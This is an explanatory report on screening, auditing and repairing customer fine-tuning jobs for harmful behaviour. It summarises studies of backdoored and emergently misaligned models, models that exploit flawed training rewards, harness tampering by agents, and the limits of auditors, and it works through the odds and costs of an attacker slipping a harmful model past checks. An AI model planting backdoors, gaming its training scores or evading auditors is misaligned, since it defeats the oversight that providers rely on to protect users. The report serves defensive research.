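Running several audits of the same job helped more reliably. The researchers had ten auditors examine a model, then gave their reports to an eleventh, which could investigate further before deciding. When the auditors had only the data and questions, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false positives, and from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate. A single auditor can fixate on one strange example, but the eleventh can check whether the others saw the same thing.

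The cost seems acceptable. One audit with the data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average tuning job in the study cost $120. Eleven audits would add roughly a tenth to the price of a job, or somewhat more if the last auditor reads all the transcripts.

Detection also varied a lot between attacks. With all the tools, the auditor caught every attack at least once, but it did worst on a dataset that gave no hint of its purpose. In one audit of the model trained on that dataset, the standard benchmark flagged 4.3% of answers, fewer than the 5.3% for the original model. When the auditor gave the trained model a high score, it had often guessed wrong about the attack. Combining a check of the training file with a test of the model can't help much if neither reveals signs of the attack.

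### False alarms that found real damage

Some of the harmless models received high scores for good reasons. The Alpaca version of GPT-4.1 answered a request for ways to destroy property, which the original model had refused, but it listed only obvious ones such as arson and graffiti. The Kashmiri version tried to answer questions about bombs and poisons in Kashmiri, but mostly produced gibberish. The model tuned on teaching examples put security holes into ordinary web forms without warning, which could harm a developer who copied the code.

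The Kashmiri and teaching-code models scored 4 and 6 in published reports. Neither would count as a false alarm at a threshold of 9, but a provider that lowered the threshold to catch more attacks would start to block models like these.

Other high scores look more like misunderstandings. The protein model had been trained to give short, confident answers about which diseases a sequence was linked to, and the auditor treated these answers as false medical information. This concern may have been justified, since the model also seemed to invent links for sequences that weren't in its training data. But the model might still suit a biologist who intended to verify every answer, and the auditor had no way to find out whether the user planned to do that.

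The customers who set off these alarms were not malicious, but some of their models were in fact damaged. A provider could therefore decide separately whether to suspend the account and whether to release the model. A customer with a damaged model would then get an explanation and perhaps a repair.

The unintended damage can be much worse in small open models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after tuning on Alpaca, depending on the random seed, but with only 0.3% after tuning on school mathematics. A study that labels both jobs "benign" would count a check's high risk score for the Alpaca model as a false positive.

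Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled auditor can, with enough effort, get a harmful answer out of almost any model, including one that tuning hasn't damaged. The auditor should therefore always try the same request on the original model and count only what the tuning changed.

### Would a newer auditor do better?

A newer model would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with one. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and is several generations old. Egler and colleagues chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse some of the dangerous material. They also tried OpenAI's o3. Using the data and questions, o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while Sonnet detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely raised false alarms, but it wasn't good at getting the adversarial models to misbehave.

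Evidence from a related task suggests that stronger auditors will catch more harmful jobs but still raise false alarms. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tests whether language models can spot illegitimate changes that AI agents make to the software around them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol found the largest share of the bad changes, but both wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones, which would be far too many for a fine-tuning service. The largest GPT 5.6 model detected 11.8 percentage points more of the planted changes than the smallest, but its false positive rate was also 3.0 points higher.

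Extra tools don't always improve audits either. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent had to discover the behaviour by questioning the model, without seeing the training data. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Another tool, which changed the model's internal activations to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3% because it often led models to report faults they didn't have. Similar distractions may also explain why extra tools sometimes made Sonnet 4 less accurate.

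The AuditBench figures aren't comparable with those for fine-tuning jobs, since the agent could make ten guesses and every model had something to find. An auditor that flagged every model would do no worse on such a test but would be useless to a provider.

A provider can also get the tuned model to describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in several hundred versions of one base model, then trained a single adapter that made those versions report their behaviours in plain words. The provider can attach the same adapter to any customer's model built on that base. The adapter doesn't need the training file, which helps when nobody can make sense of the file.

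Shenoy and colleagues tried this on nine models that they had covertly tuned to comply with harmful requests, following an attack from earlier research. The adapter had not been trained on anything similar. Given five guesses per model, the method named the behaviour 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once in five runs for seven of the nine models. But the adapter has a high false positive rate, because when applied to an ordinary model it tends to report behaviours from its own training. For now, it would be better used to suggest ideas for an auditor to test than to justify blocking a model.

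*CANARY* (2026) also looks inside the model, searching its activations for traces of harmful training, on the theory that these appear before the model's answers become noticeably worse. Egler and colleagues, whose auditor had no tools for reading a model's internals, had suggested adding them.

### What defenders of screening can reply

Egler and colleagues report, drawing on earlier research, that a filter that judges examples one at a time can't reliably catch a harmful job whose examples are each harmless on their own. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this problem, which is different from the errors classifiers make on plainly harmful examples.

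However, a provider can screen a file as a whole instead of judging each example separately. In the auditing study, reading only the data detected slightly more attacks than the standard benchmark did and had a higher AUROC (0.849 against 0.761). An auditor can do this before the job runs, so the provider keeps much of screening's original advantage.

Later work on predicting a dataset's effects gives mixed support. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. Leading models predicted poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

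A more structured method reached 0.801. An agent first explores the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how consistently the data push towards each fault. The forecast is then

$$p=\sigma\big(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\alpha$ is how often the fault appeared in past tuning runs, $\gamma$ is the score for this fault, $B$ is the dataset's highest score for any fault, and $b$ is how often the model showed the fault before tuning. The weights $w$ come from past runs on weaker models. Nearly all the useful information about the data came from $B$, so a file that pushes hard towards one fault is a warning about others too. A filter that looks for separate categories of content would miss this.

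The same signals helped to pick out individual examples. Chen and colleagues used them to flag and remove examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, then tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about misconduct, all four did at least as well as versions tuned on the full data, on a random half of it, or on data filtered without the signals. Results were mixed against versions tuned after deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement over the full data was within the margin of error. The study concerns faults that customers cause by accident as much as by design, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

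*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model in unexpected ways. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers picked the correct side effect from two options 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, although larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. These models may have done much better than those in the forecasting study because choosing the likelier of two effects is presumably easier than estimating the probability of one.

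Human review is therefore a poor final check on data like this. Ye and colleagues mention that even Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out after release to have made the model less honest.

A provider can also use what it knows about the customer to interpret the auditor's score. If the auditor's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate held in practice, a high score would multiply the odds that a job is malicious by about 56. If one in 1,000 jobs from established customers is malicious, a flagged job from that group would have only a 5% chance of being malicious. If one in 50 jobs from new, unverified accounts is malicious, the chance would be 53%. The same score could therefore justify blocking a new account's model but only asking an established customer about the job. If a customer tunes an already tuned model, the review should cover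 the files from every round of tuning, not just the latest.

Finally, an imperfect check is still worth having, because each failed attempt costs the attacker money. At present the cost would be small. If the auditor catches 56.2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a malicious customer has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through in three tries, and would spend about $270 on average at the prices in the study. An attacker who knew which attacks the auditor usually misses would spend less.

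Closing an account after the first confirmed detection would reduce the attacker's chance of success per account from 82% over three tries to 44%, and the attacker would have to pass the provider's identity checks again after every failure. The auditor may also be open to manipulation. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

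## Does repair remove harmful behaviour or hide it?

The repairs described earlier often brought attack success rates close to zero, but most of those rates came from tests that used standard requests. A repaired model can pass such a test either because the harmful behaviour is gone or because it now appears only in situations the test doesn't cover.

### What each answer predicts

Let $h(c)$ be the share of harmful answers a model gives in context $c$, such as ordinary chat, coding, or prompts that contain a particular cue. The share of the damage that remains after repair is then

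$$R(c)=\frac{h_{\text{repaired}}(c)-h_{\text{original}}(c)}{h_{\text{tuned}}(c)-h_{\text{original}}(c)}$$

$R$ is 1 if the repair achieved nothing and 0 if the model is back to its original rate. If repair removes the behaviour, $R$ should be near 0 in every context. If repair hides it, $R$ should be near 0 in ordinary chat but clearly higher when the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

If someone trains the repaired model on a few more harmful examples, behaviour that was only hidden should return faster than behaviour that was removed. Hidden behaviour may also leave traces in the model's internal activations. A repair can also do some of both, removing most of the harmful behaviour but leaving a little that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue.

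### Insecure code followed by good examples

In April 2026, a team that included several discoverers of emergent misalignment tested whether further training on good examples removes it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with security holes, which makes these models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned them again on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, as a provider might to repair a customer's model. OpenAI had let the team fine-tune without its safety filters, so the results don't show whether its checks would have stopped the first round of training.

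The test had eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each amount of repair data, the team trained three models with different random seeds and collected 100 answers to each question. They asked the questions both in the ordinary way and with a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code data.

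After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the code-like prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The misaligned answers appeared mainly on two of the eight questions.

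Three models answered eight questions 100 times each, giving 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is only about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one for the ordinary prompt. The team describes the misalignment on the two questions as substantial, but even if all the misaligned answers came from those questions, the average rate on them would be only about 1.6%.

The repair also removed most of the damage under the code-like prompt. The team didn't state the rate before repair, but GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same prompt. By that rough comparison, $R$ is below 2%. The result is good evidence that harmful behaviour can remain after a clean standard test, but weak evidence that repair mostly hides it.

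The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, and in GPT-4o with repair data based on Alpaca instead. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment when given the code-like prompt, even after about 43,000 good examples. Other coding-related prompts also triggered it, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

### Good and bad examples in the same job

Mixing good examples into the original job was much less effective than adding them afterwards. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code and good conversations together.

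| Training data and test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, code-like prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, code-like prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any mix up to 90% insecure code, ordinary prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

Reducing the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly changed GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the code-like prompt, and some misalignment remained even at 5%.

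The training objective suggests why. If a share $p$ of the data is insecure code, training minimizes

$$p\,L_{\text{code}}(\theta)+(1-p)\,L_{\text{good}}(\theta)$$

A model can fit both the code data and the good conversations by behaving badly only when a prompt looks like the code data, so the good examples penalise bad behaviour only on other prompts. The team similarly suggests that fine-tuning changes both the model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that good data mainly corrects the general ones.

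Models may learn to confine harmful behaviour behind a cue even without harmless examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training three families of models only on harmful examples with cues, and presents this confinement as a basic property of emergent misalignment. If that's right, some of the separation between harmful and normal behaviour may already exist before a provider begins its repair.

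These results are evidence against relying on safety-data mixing. They don't show that methods such as SafeInstr fail, because the good data here was general conversation rather than harmful requests with safe answers. But a provider can't conclude from a model's good behaviour in ordinary chat that mixing has worked.

They are also evidence against relying on a standard release gate. A gate that used only the ordinary questions would have passed the GPT-4o models at every mix, although up to a quarter of their answers were misaligned in a coding context. For a customer who tunes a model on code, coding is probably the main use, so the customer's users would encounter the cue constantly. The provider can find such a problem by using the training file to write the gate's tests, as in the auditing study.

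Sometimes the cue is in data that seems justified, such as the insecure code for teaching that was classed as harmless in the auditing study. In the April study, GPT-4.1 models trained on this kind of data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included a classroom setting, and almost never under the ordinary prompt. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both prompts. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

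The team also examined inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally. After GPT-4.1 was trained this way on deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave no misaligned answers under the ordinary prompt. However, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned when the instruction returned, and 2.4% were misaligned under a harmless instruction with nearly the opposite meaning. A provider might therefore remove the exact instruction from its service and still leave unanticipated cues that trigger the behaviour.

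Repair data can introduce a new cue that makes misaligned answers more likely. In a small follow-up project, one person tuned an undamaged Qwen2.5-7B model on the team's 10,000 good conversations. The software had automatically added Qwen's default system prompt to every example. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time when given the part of that prompt that names Qwen, and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave none in either case. Two more training runs produced similar gaps.

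This evidence is weaker because most of the test questions were new and the tuned model also became less coherent when the prompt named Qwen. Some conversations may have contained poor answers from earlier turns. Still, a provider can easily guard against the problem by first trying its repair data on an undamaged model.

### What survives later training

Concern about hidden behaviour began with deliberate backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a cue, then gave them safety training. According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to make it misbehave. The adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the cue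 better.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that misalignment could survive safety training even without a planted cue. Their models had learned to exploit flaws in how training tasks were scored, and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions. This is an $R$ of up to 0.7, far higher than in the GPT-4o experiment.

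Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then continued its general training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how they had planted it, and one version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Early improvement during repair therefore doesn't reliably predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

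The experiments by Huang and colleagues are more encouraging. They planted a backdoor in a Qwen3-8B agent and then tried to remove it without using its cue. To do this, they planted a second backdoor with a cue they knew and trained the model to ignore that cue, hoping the original backdoor would disappear too.

The first step alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. The backdoor survived intact in 15 experiments and partly in 10, and in another 19 the old cue triggered the new behaviour. These three groups make up 38% of the experiments, so the published figures leave about 6% unaccounted for. After the second step, the original behaviour appeared less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The method worked better when the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to mention the cue and decline (14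 of 18).

A model can stop acting on a cue and still recognise it. The researchers found traces of the original cue in the middle-layer activations of one repaired model, although the model behaved normally. Recognition does no harm by itself, but it might make the harmful behaviour easier to restore. Such traces don't prove that the repair failed, but they give a provider reason to test further.

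Backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers planted two to four in the same model, and the first step erased only about 36% of them. Training directly against one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others, so a provider that finds one cue in a customer's file may be able to remove backdoors it hasn't found. All these results come from one modest-sized model and one set of agent tasks.

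### A repair that removed a planted backdoor

The strongest evidence that repair removes harmful behaviour comes from the one-example repair. Zhang and colleagues tuned three models on data that made them comply with harmful requests when a cue was present, then repaired them with their usual example, which didn't contain the cue. The table shows attack success rates before tuning, after tuning and after repair.

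| Test requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 1.5% → 92.7% → 0% | 23.6% → 82.4% → 18.2% | 12.1% → 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Without the cue | 1.5% → 12.4% → 0% | 23.6% → 45.5% → 15.5% | 12.1% → 58.2% → 9.1% |

With the cue, all three models ended below their original rates, so $R$ was slightly negative. Mistral and Qwen still complied a little more often with the cue than without it, but the gaps were only nine and five answers out of 330, which could easily be chance.

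Llama provides the strongest evidence. An ordinary safety test would have caught the backdoors in Mistral and Qwen, because both models complied with about half of the harmful requests even without the cue.

The repair also worked when the training data was designed to counteract the repair example. That data raised Llama's attack success rate to 95.8%, and the repair again reduced it to 0%. This matters because a malicious customer might learn which example a provider uses. But the same kind of repair did much worse in the TRACE study, so the backdoor result needs an independent test too.

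### Why the findings differ

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If the repaired Llama model had a true failure rate of 0.41%, the same as GPT-4o's under the code-like prompt, it would have a 26% chance of showing no failures in 330 requests. The backdoor experiment therefore rules out a high remaining failure rate, but not one as low as GPT-4o's.

The studies also measured different behaviour. If a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the model can pass the test by refusing them again. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions, where refusing isn't the right response. The model has to relearn how to give good answers on many subjects, which is probably harder to teach with one example. A repair that restores refusals might therefore leave emergent misalignment largely in place.

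The repair data may matter even more. Zhang and colleagues trained on a refusal and tested with harmful requests. A harmful request is still harmful with a cue added, so a general lesson about refusing could still apply. The April team trained on general conversations and tested with code-like prompts, and the Anthropic researchers trained on chat and tested agents. In all three studies, repair worked best where the test resembled the repair data. This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

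Knowing the cue doesn't explain the difference, because the one-example repair didn't include it and the good conversations weren't chosen to resemble insecure code. But knowing the cue did help both groups check for remaining damage. Outside an experiment, a provider may not know the cue, and then couldn't tell a backdoor that survived the repair from one that the repair had removed.

A host can at least search the customer's training file for possible cues and test the repaired model with each one. This should work best when the bad examples all come from one source, such as a set of old support tickets.

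### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this by testing the same repairs on the same damaged models. They would give some base models a backdoor that overrides refusals and others emergent misalignment. One team would then repair all of them without knowing which cues trigger the harmful behaviour. The repairs would include one safety example, a patch like TRACE's, and 10,000 good conversations. An equal amount of neutral training would show how much of the damage fades without a targeted repair.

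A second group, which knew the cues, would test the original, damaged and repaired models in at least four contexts: ordinary prompts, prompts with the exact cue, prompts with a similar cue, and prompts in the format of the customer's task. They would calculate $R$ for each repair in each context.

The experiment also needs models tuned on harmless data in the same format. Without them, researchers might blame hidden misalignment for a change that any training in that format would have caused. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns, based on seven experimental set-ups, that researchers can misread their results when prompts differ between training and testing.

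If the true failure rate is 0.41%, the tests would need about 730 answers per context to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 answers with no failures. They should also vary the questions, since repeating eight questions hundreds of times reveals little about how the model behaves on other subjects.

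Finally, they would retrain the repaired and original models on a few harmful examples and compare how quickly each became harmful. The original is an essential baseline because even undamaged models can lose their refusals within a few training steps. If the repaired model had an $R$ near zero in every context and was no easier to corrupt than the original, removal would be the better explanation. If its failures returned with the cue, or after much less retraining than the original needed, the repair would have hidden at least some of the behaviour.

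### What a provider can claim about a repaired model

For now, a provider can make claims only about the behaviour it has tested. After a result like the one for Llama, it could say that the repaired model complied with none of 330 harmful requests containing a known cue. If the requests were a random sample, this would put the true compliance rate for similar requests below about 0.9%. The provider couldn't claim that the model has no backdoors or that it will behave well in untested contexts.

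A claim that repair worked should also name the kind of harm. A low attack success rate is evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. Testing for emergent misalignment requires asking the model ordinary questions, including some in the format of the customer's data. If the customer is building a coding assistant, test results in a coding context are more relevant than a perfect score in general chat.

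A provider using LoRA can make a stronger claim to have removed harmful behaviour if it discards the customer's adapter, removes the suspicious examples and trains a new adapter on the rest. This is slower than a repair that takes seconds, but the new adapter can't contain anything learned from the deleted examples. It could still learn harmful behaviour from bad examples the provider missed, so it would need the same tests as a repaired model.

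## What wrong decisions cost and who pays

When a provider lets a harmful job through, the damage is much the same whichever check failed. The provider serves a model that helps with scams or gives a student dangerous advice, and most of the people it hurts had no part in the tuning. When a provider acts against a harmless job, the consequences depend on whether it rejected the training data or repaired the model.

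| Option | What an honest customer loses | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Time spent finding and deleting examples, or the whole project if it needs them | A sale, but little computing time |
| Constrained training | Part of the improvement it paid for | Perhaps a dissatisfied customer |
| Repair | Answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | Seconds of computing, plus a second safety test |
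| Release gate | A finished model and the time spent waiting for it | The training run, if it refunds the job |

A wrongful block at the release gate wastes the most, but the customer at least knows about it. If the model learned too little, or repair made it too cautious, the customer may never find out why.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a service trains 10,000 models, 20 of them for malicious customers, and audits every job with the full set of tools that Egler and colleagues tested (56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate). The share of flags that are right is

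$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the malicious share of jobs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The table gives the result for 20 malicious jobs and for 200.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 98 | 53% |

The auditor is equally good in both rows. With 20 malicious jobs, nine in ten flags are wrong because honest customers far outnumber malicious ones. No provider seems to publish how many of its jobs are malicious, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to the truth.

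When malicious jobs are rare, a provider gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching more attacks. With 20 malicious jobs, catching all of them would raise the share of flags that are correct from 10% to only 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 53%. But to be confident of a rate that low, a provider would need to see about 3,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm, and the study had only five harmless jobs.

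If the provider rejects every flagged job, it turns away about nine honest customers for each malicious one it stops in the first row, and fewer than one in the second. Losing nine honest customers seems justified to stop someone who wants help with a weapon, but excessive to stop someone who wants a rude chatbot. Rejection also does less good if the malicious customer can tune an open model instead. Refusing all 10,000 jobs would stop the remaining nine malicious customers, but turn away about 1,100 more honest ones for each.

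### Repair or review instead of rejection

Instead of rejecting a flagged job, the provider could repair the model and deliver it, or ask a person to review the job first. The next table assumes that repair works on 90% of malicious jobs and that a human reviewer judges 90% of flagged jobs correctly. Both figures are guesses chosen to make the comparison easy.

| Response | Harmful models served, of 20 | Harmful models served, of 200 | Honest customers refused | Honest customers' models altered |
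|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged jobs | 9 | 88 | about 100 | 0 |
| Repair flagged models | 10 | 99 | 0 | about 100 |
| Review flagged jobs, then reject | 10 | 99 | about 10 | 0 |
| Repair every model | 2 | 20 | 0 | all |

With 20 malicious jobs, switching from rejection to repair lets through about one more harmful model and spares 100 honest customers a refusal. Most of the remaining harm comes from jobs the auditor never flagged, so rejecting the flagged ones instead of repairing them prevents little additional harm. With 200 malicious jobs, the same switch lets through 11 more harmful models and spares 98 honest customers, which makes rejection easier to defend.

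Repairing every model looks best by far because it also reaches the jobs the auditor missed, but that result depends almost entirely on the assumed 90%. A repair could restore ordinary refusals but leave a backdoor in place, and the provider would then serve the model with more confidence than before. Side effects also matter more when every model is repaired. If repair spoiled just one model in 100, it would hurt as many honest customers as rejection does, and nobody would tell them about the damage.

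Human review is practical at these volumes. At two hours per flag (another guess), the 111 flags in the first case would take 222 hours, or about 20 hours for each malicious job flagged. With 200 malicious jobs, review would take under four hours for each one flagged. Besides the training file, the reviewer needs to see the auditor's evidence, such as a harmful answer that the original model refused to give. The researchers whom Ye and colleagues tested were right 63% of the time, and a reviewer with the same accuracy would uphold about 37 of the 100 false alarms.

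### Customers' accounts of wrongful rejection

OpenAI doesn't publish how often it wrongly rejects a job. The main public evidence is customers' posts on its forum. This evidence is weak because customers whose jobs succeed rarely post about it and readers can't inspect the files. The posts do give an idea of how a rejection affects customers.

The customers in *Fine-tuning blocked* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* complain that their files were rejected after OpenAI's public moderation tool had passed them. The second customer writes that the tool flagged none of the examples, but later writes that it flagged "hardly anything".

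An academic describes a more serious case in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. OpenAI blocked an attempt to train GPT-4o mini to classify political debate, though the same task had gone through on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team suggested removing the problem examples, but then the new model would not have been comparable with the old one. The academic next tried a public benchmark of political tweets and got the same error. Another customer in the thread removed the 17 of 900 examples that the public tool flagged, and OpenAI still refused the rest.

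Some customers got their files accepted by deleting data. One cut a file from 120 lines to 15, according to another post in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. A customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* kept only 6% of the examples and still failed. Microsoft's customers have similar complaints. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a GPT-4o file that Microsoft rejected for violence.

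Some of these rejections may have been correct. One complaint concerned election campaign emails, which may have broken OpenAI's rules on political campaigning. Inconsistent decisions are harder to defend. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reports running two jobs at once on the same data, except that the instructions were labelled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other.

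In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was only teaching a model to plan data analysis. The dataset passed the safety test once and later failed it, which is the clearest sign of a fault on OpenAI's side. The reply announcing OpenAI's fix advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting a rejected job.

### How much to tell a rejected customer

When their training data is rejected, honest customers want to know which lines to fix. Detailed rejection messages might also help a malicious customer work out what the filter looks for, though nobody seems to have measured how much they help.

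Vague rejection messages protect the filter less than they appear to. Customers in the forum threads describe cutting a file into pieces and submitting each one to see which fails. If one bad line causes the rejection, halving the file repeatedly finds it among 1,000 lines in about ten submissions. If OpenAI rejects files with too many violations, every piece might pass while the whole file fails, which would explain why some customers could train on subsets. Malicious customers can run the same tests in either case, and they are probably more patient. A limit on resubmissions would hinder them more than vague messages do.

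The value of secrecy also depends on the attack. Telling a customer that line 212 contains a threat reveals little, since any public classifier would flag it. When an attack uses benign-looking data, there may be no offending line to name. The attacker would have learned nothing useful from a line-by-line report on the 1% adversarial file in the auditing study, since OpenAI's public tool flagged only ordinary examples in it.

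A provider could therefore identify the flagged lines when they are plainly harmful, as Microsoft's messages are apparently meant to do. When an auditor suspects the job as a whole, the provider could give only the general reason and offer a human review. That wouldn't much help the academic with the political tweets, because the flagged lines were the point of the project. Such customers need a way to get an exception, and several on OpenAI's forum say they waited weeks for an answer.

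### Computing time and refunds

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives an example in which OpenAI spends 20 minutes on safety checks of the data, four hours on training and 30 minutes on safety tests of the resulting model. The customer pays $400 for the training, at $100 an hour, and nothing for the checks.

Screening takes little time per job, but it runs on every job and saves training only on those it rejects. In OpenAI's example, screening takes 20 minutes and stopping a job saves four and a half hours of training and testing, so screening saves time overall only if it stops more than about 7% of jobs. The auditor in the earlier calculation flagged 1% to 2%. An hour of screening probably needs much less hardware than an hour of training, which would lower the threshold for saving computing. When bad files are rare, saving computing is a weak reason to screen,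 and preventing the creation of a harmful model is a better one.

Repair takes almost no time by comparison. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, adding their prepared patch to 10,000 models would take just over an hour, and the one-example repair would take about 42 hours. Testing each repaired model again would take much longer, since another 30-minute test takes 120 times as long as the one-example repair.

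Repeated audits fall in between. Auditing 10,000 jobs once with the cheap set of tools, at about $1 each, would cost $10,000 and catch four of 20 malicious jobs. Auditing each job eleven times would cost at least $110,000 and catch about ten, so each extra catch would cost about $17,000. If 200 of the jobs were malicious, each extra catch would cost about $1,700. Egler and colleagues note that the auditor with 56.2% detection cost more because it used extra tools, but they don't give a figure.

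A release gate that blocks a model or breaks down wastes the whole training run. A job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows 47 minutes of training, then at least 41 minutes of attempts to run the safety test before OpenAI marked the job as failed because of an internal error.

Who pays for that waste depends on refunds. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks. OpenAI's billing guide covers jobs that fail because of OpenAI's errors, but doesn't specify who pays when training succeeds and the safety test then blocks the model. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer called thomas11 demanded a refund after OpenAI blocked a $500 job for harassment. The customer said the data taught a programming language and contained no negative words. OpenAI's support chatbot replied that OpenAI had never taken the money,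 because the job had failed.

A provider can easily afford such refunds. At the $120 average price in the auditing study, refunding all 111 flagged jobs would cost about $13,300, roughly 1% of the revenue from 10,000 jobs. But the fee is often the customer's smallest loss, because a refund doesn't cover the weeks spent preparing data or a delayed product launch. thomas11 had already spent another week trying to rerun the job.

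Refunds for blocked jobs also make repeated attacks cheaper. With full refunds, an attacker pays only for the job that succeeds, so the average cost of getting one harmful model past the auditor falls from about $270 to $120. The provider could refund a customer's first blocked job automatically and later ones only after review. Together AI's *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs* (2025) describes a stricter rule for customers who cancel their own jobs, under which they pay for every training step already completed.

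### When a second check helps

Two checks in series catch more than one does, but how much more depends on whether they miss the same jobs. Suppose each misses 10% of malicious jobs. If their errors are independent, 10% of 10% get past both, or 2 jobs in 200. If the same jobs fool both checks, 20 get through and the second check has added nothing. In general, if the checks miss shares $m_A$ and $m_B$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$,

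$$P(\text{both miss})=m_Am_B+\rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 11 jobs in 200 would get through.

Errors can be correlated even when the checks work in completely different ways, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose 90% of malicious jobs are crude and each check catches 95% of them, while the other 10% are carefully prepared and each check catches only 5%. Each check then misses 14% overall. Multiplying those miss rates gives about 2% of malicious jobs getting past both checks, but the true figure is about 9%, nearly all of them carefully prepared. A provider that measured its checks only on crude attacks would badly overestimate how well they work together.

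In the auditing study, at a 1% false positive rate, reading the training data alone caught 23.1% of real attacks and the standard benchmark alone caught 19.4%. If the two checks missed attacks independently, using both would catch 38.0%. If the benchmark caught only attacks that the data also revealed, the total would be 23.1%. An auditor that used both and could also question the models caught 35.6%. The data and the benchmark therefore probably reveal largely different attacks, though some of the improvement may have come from questioning the models.

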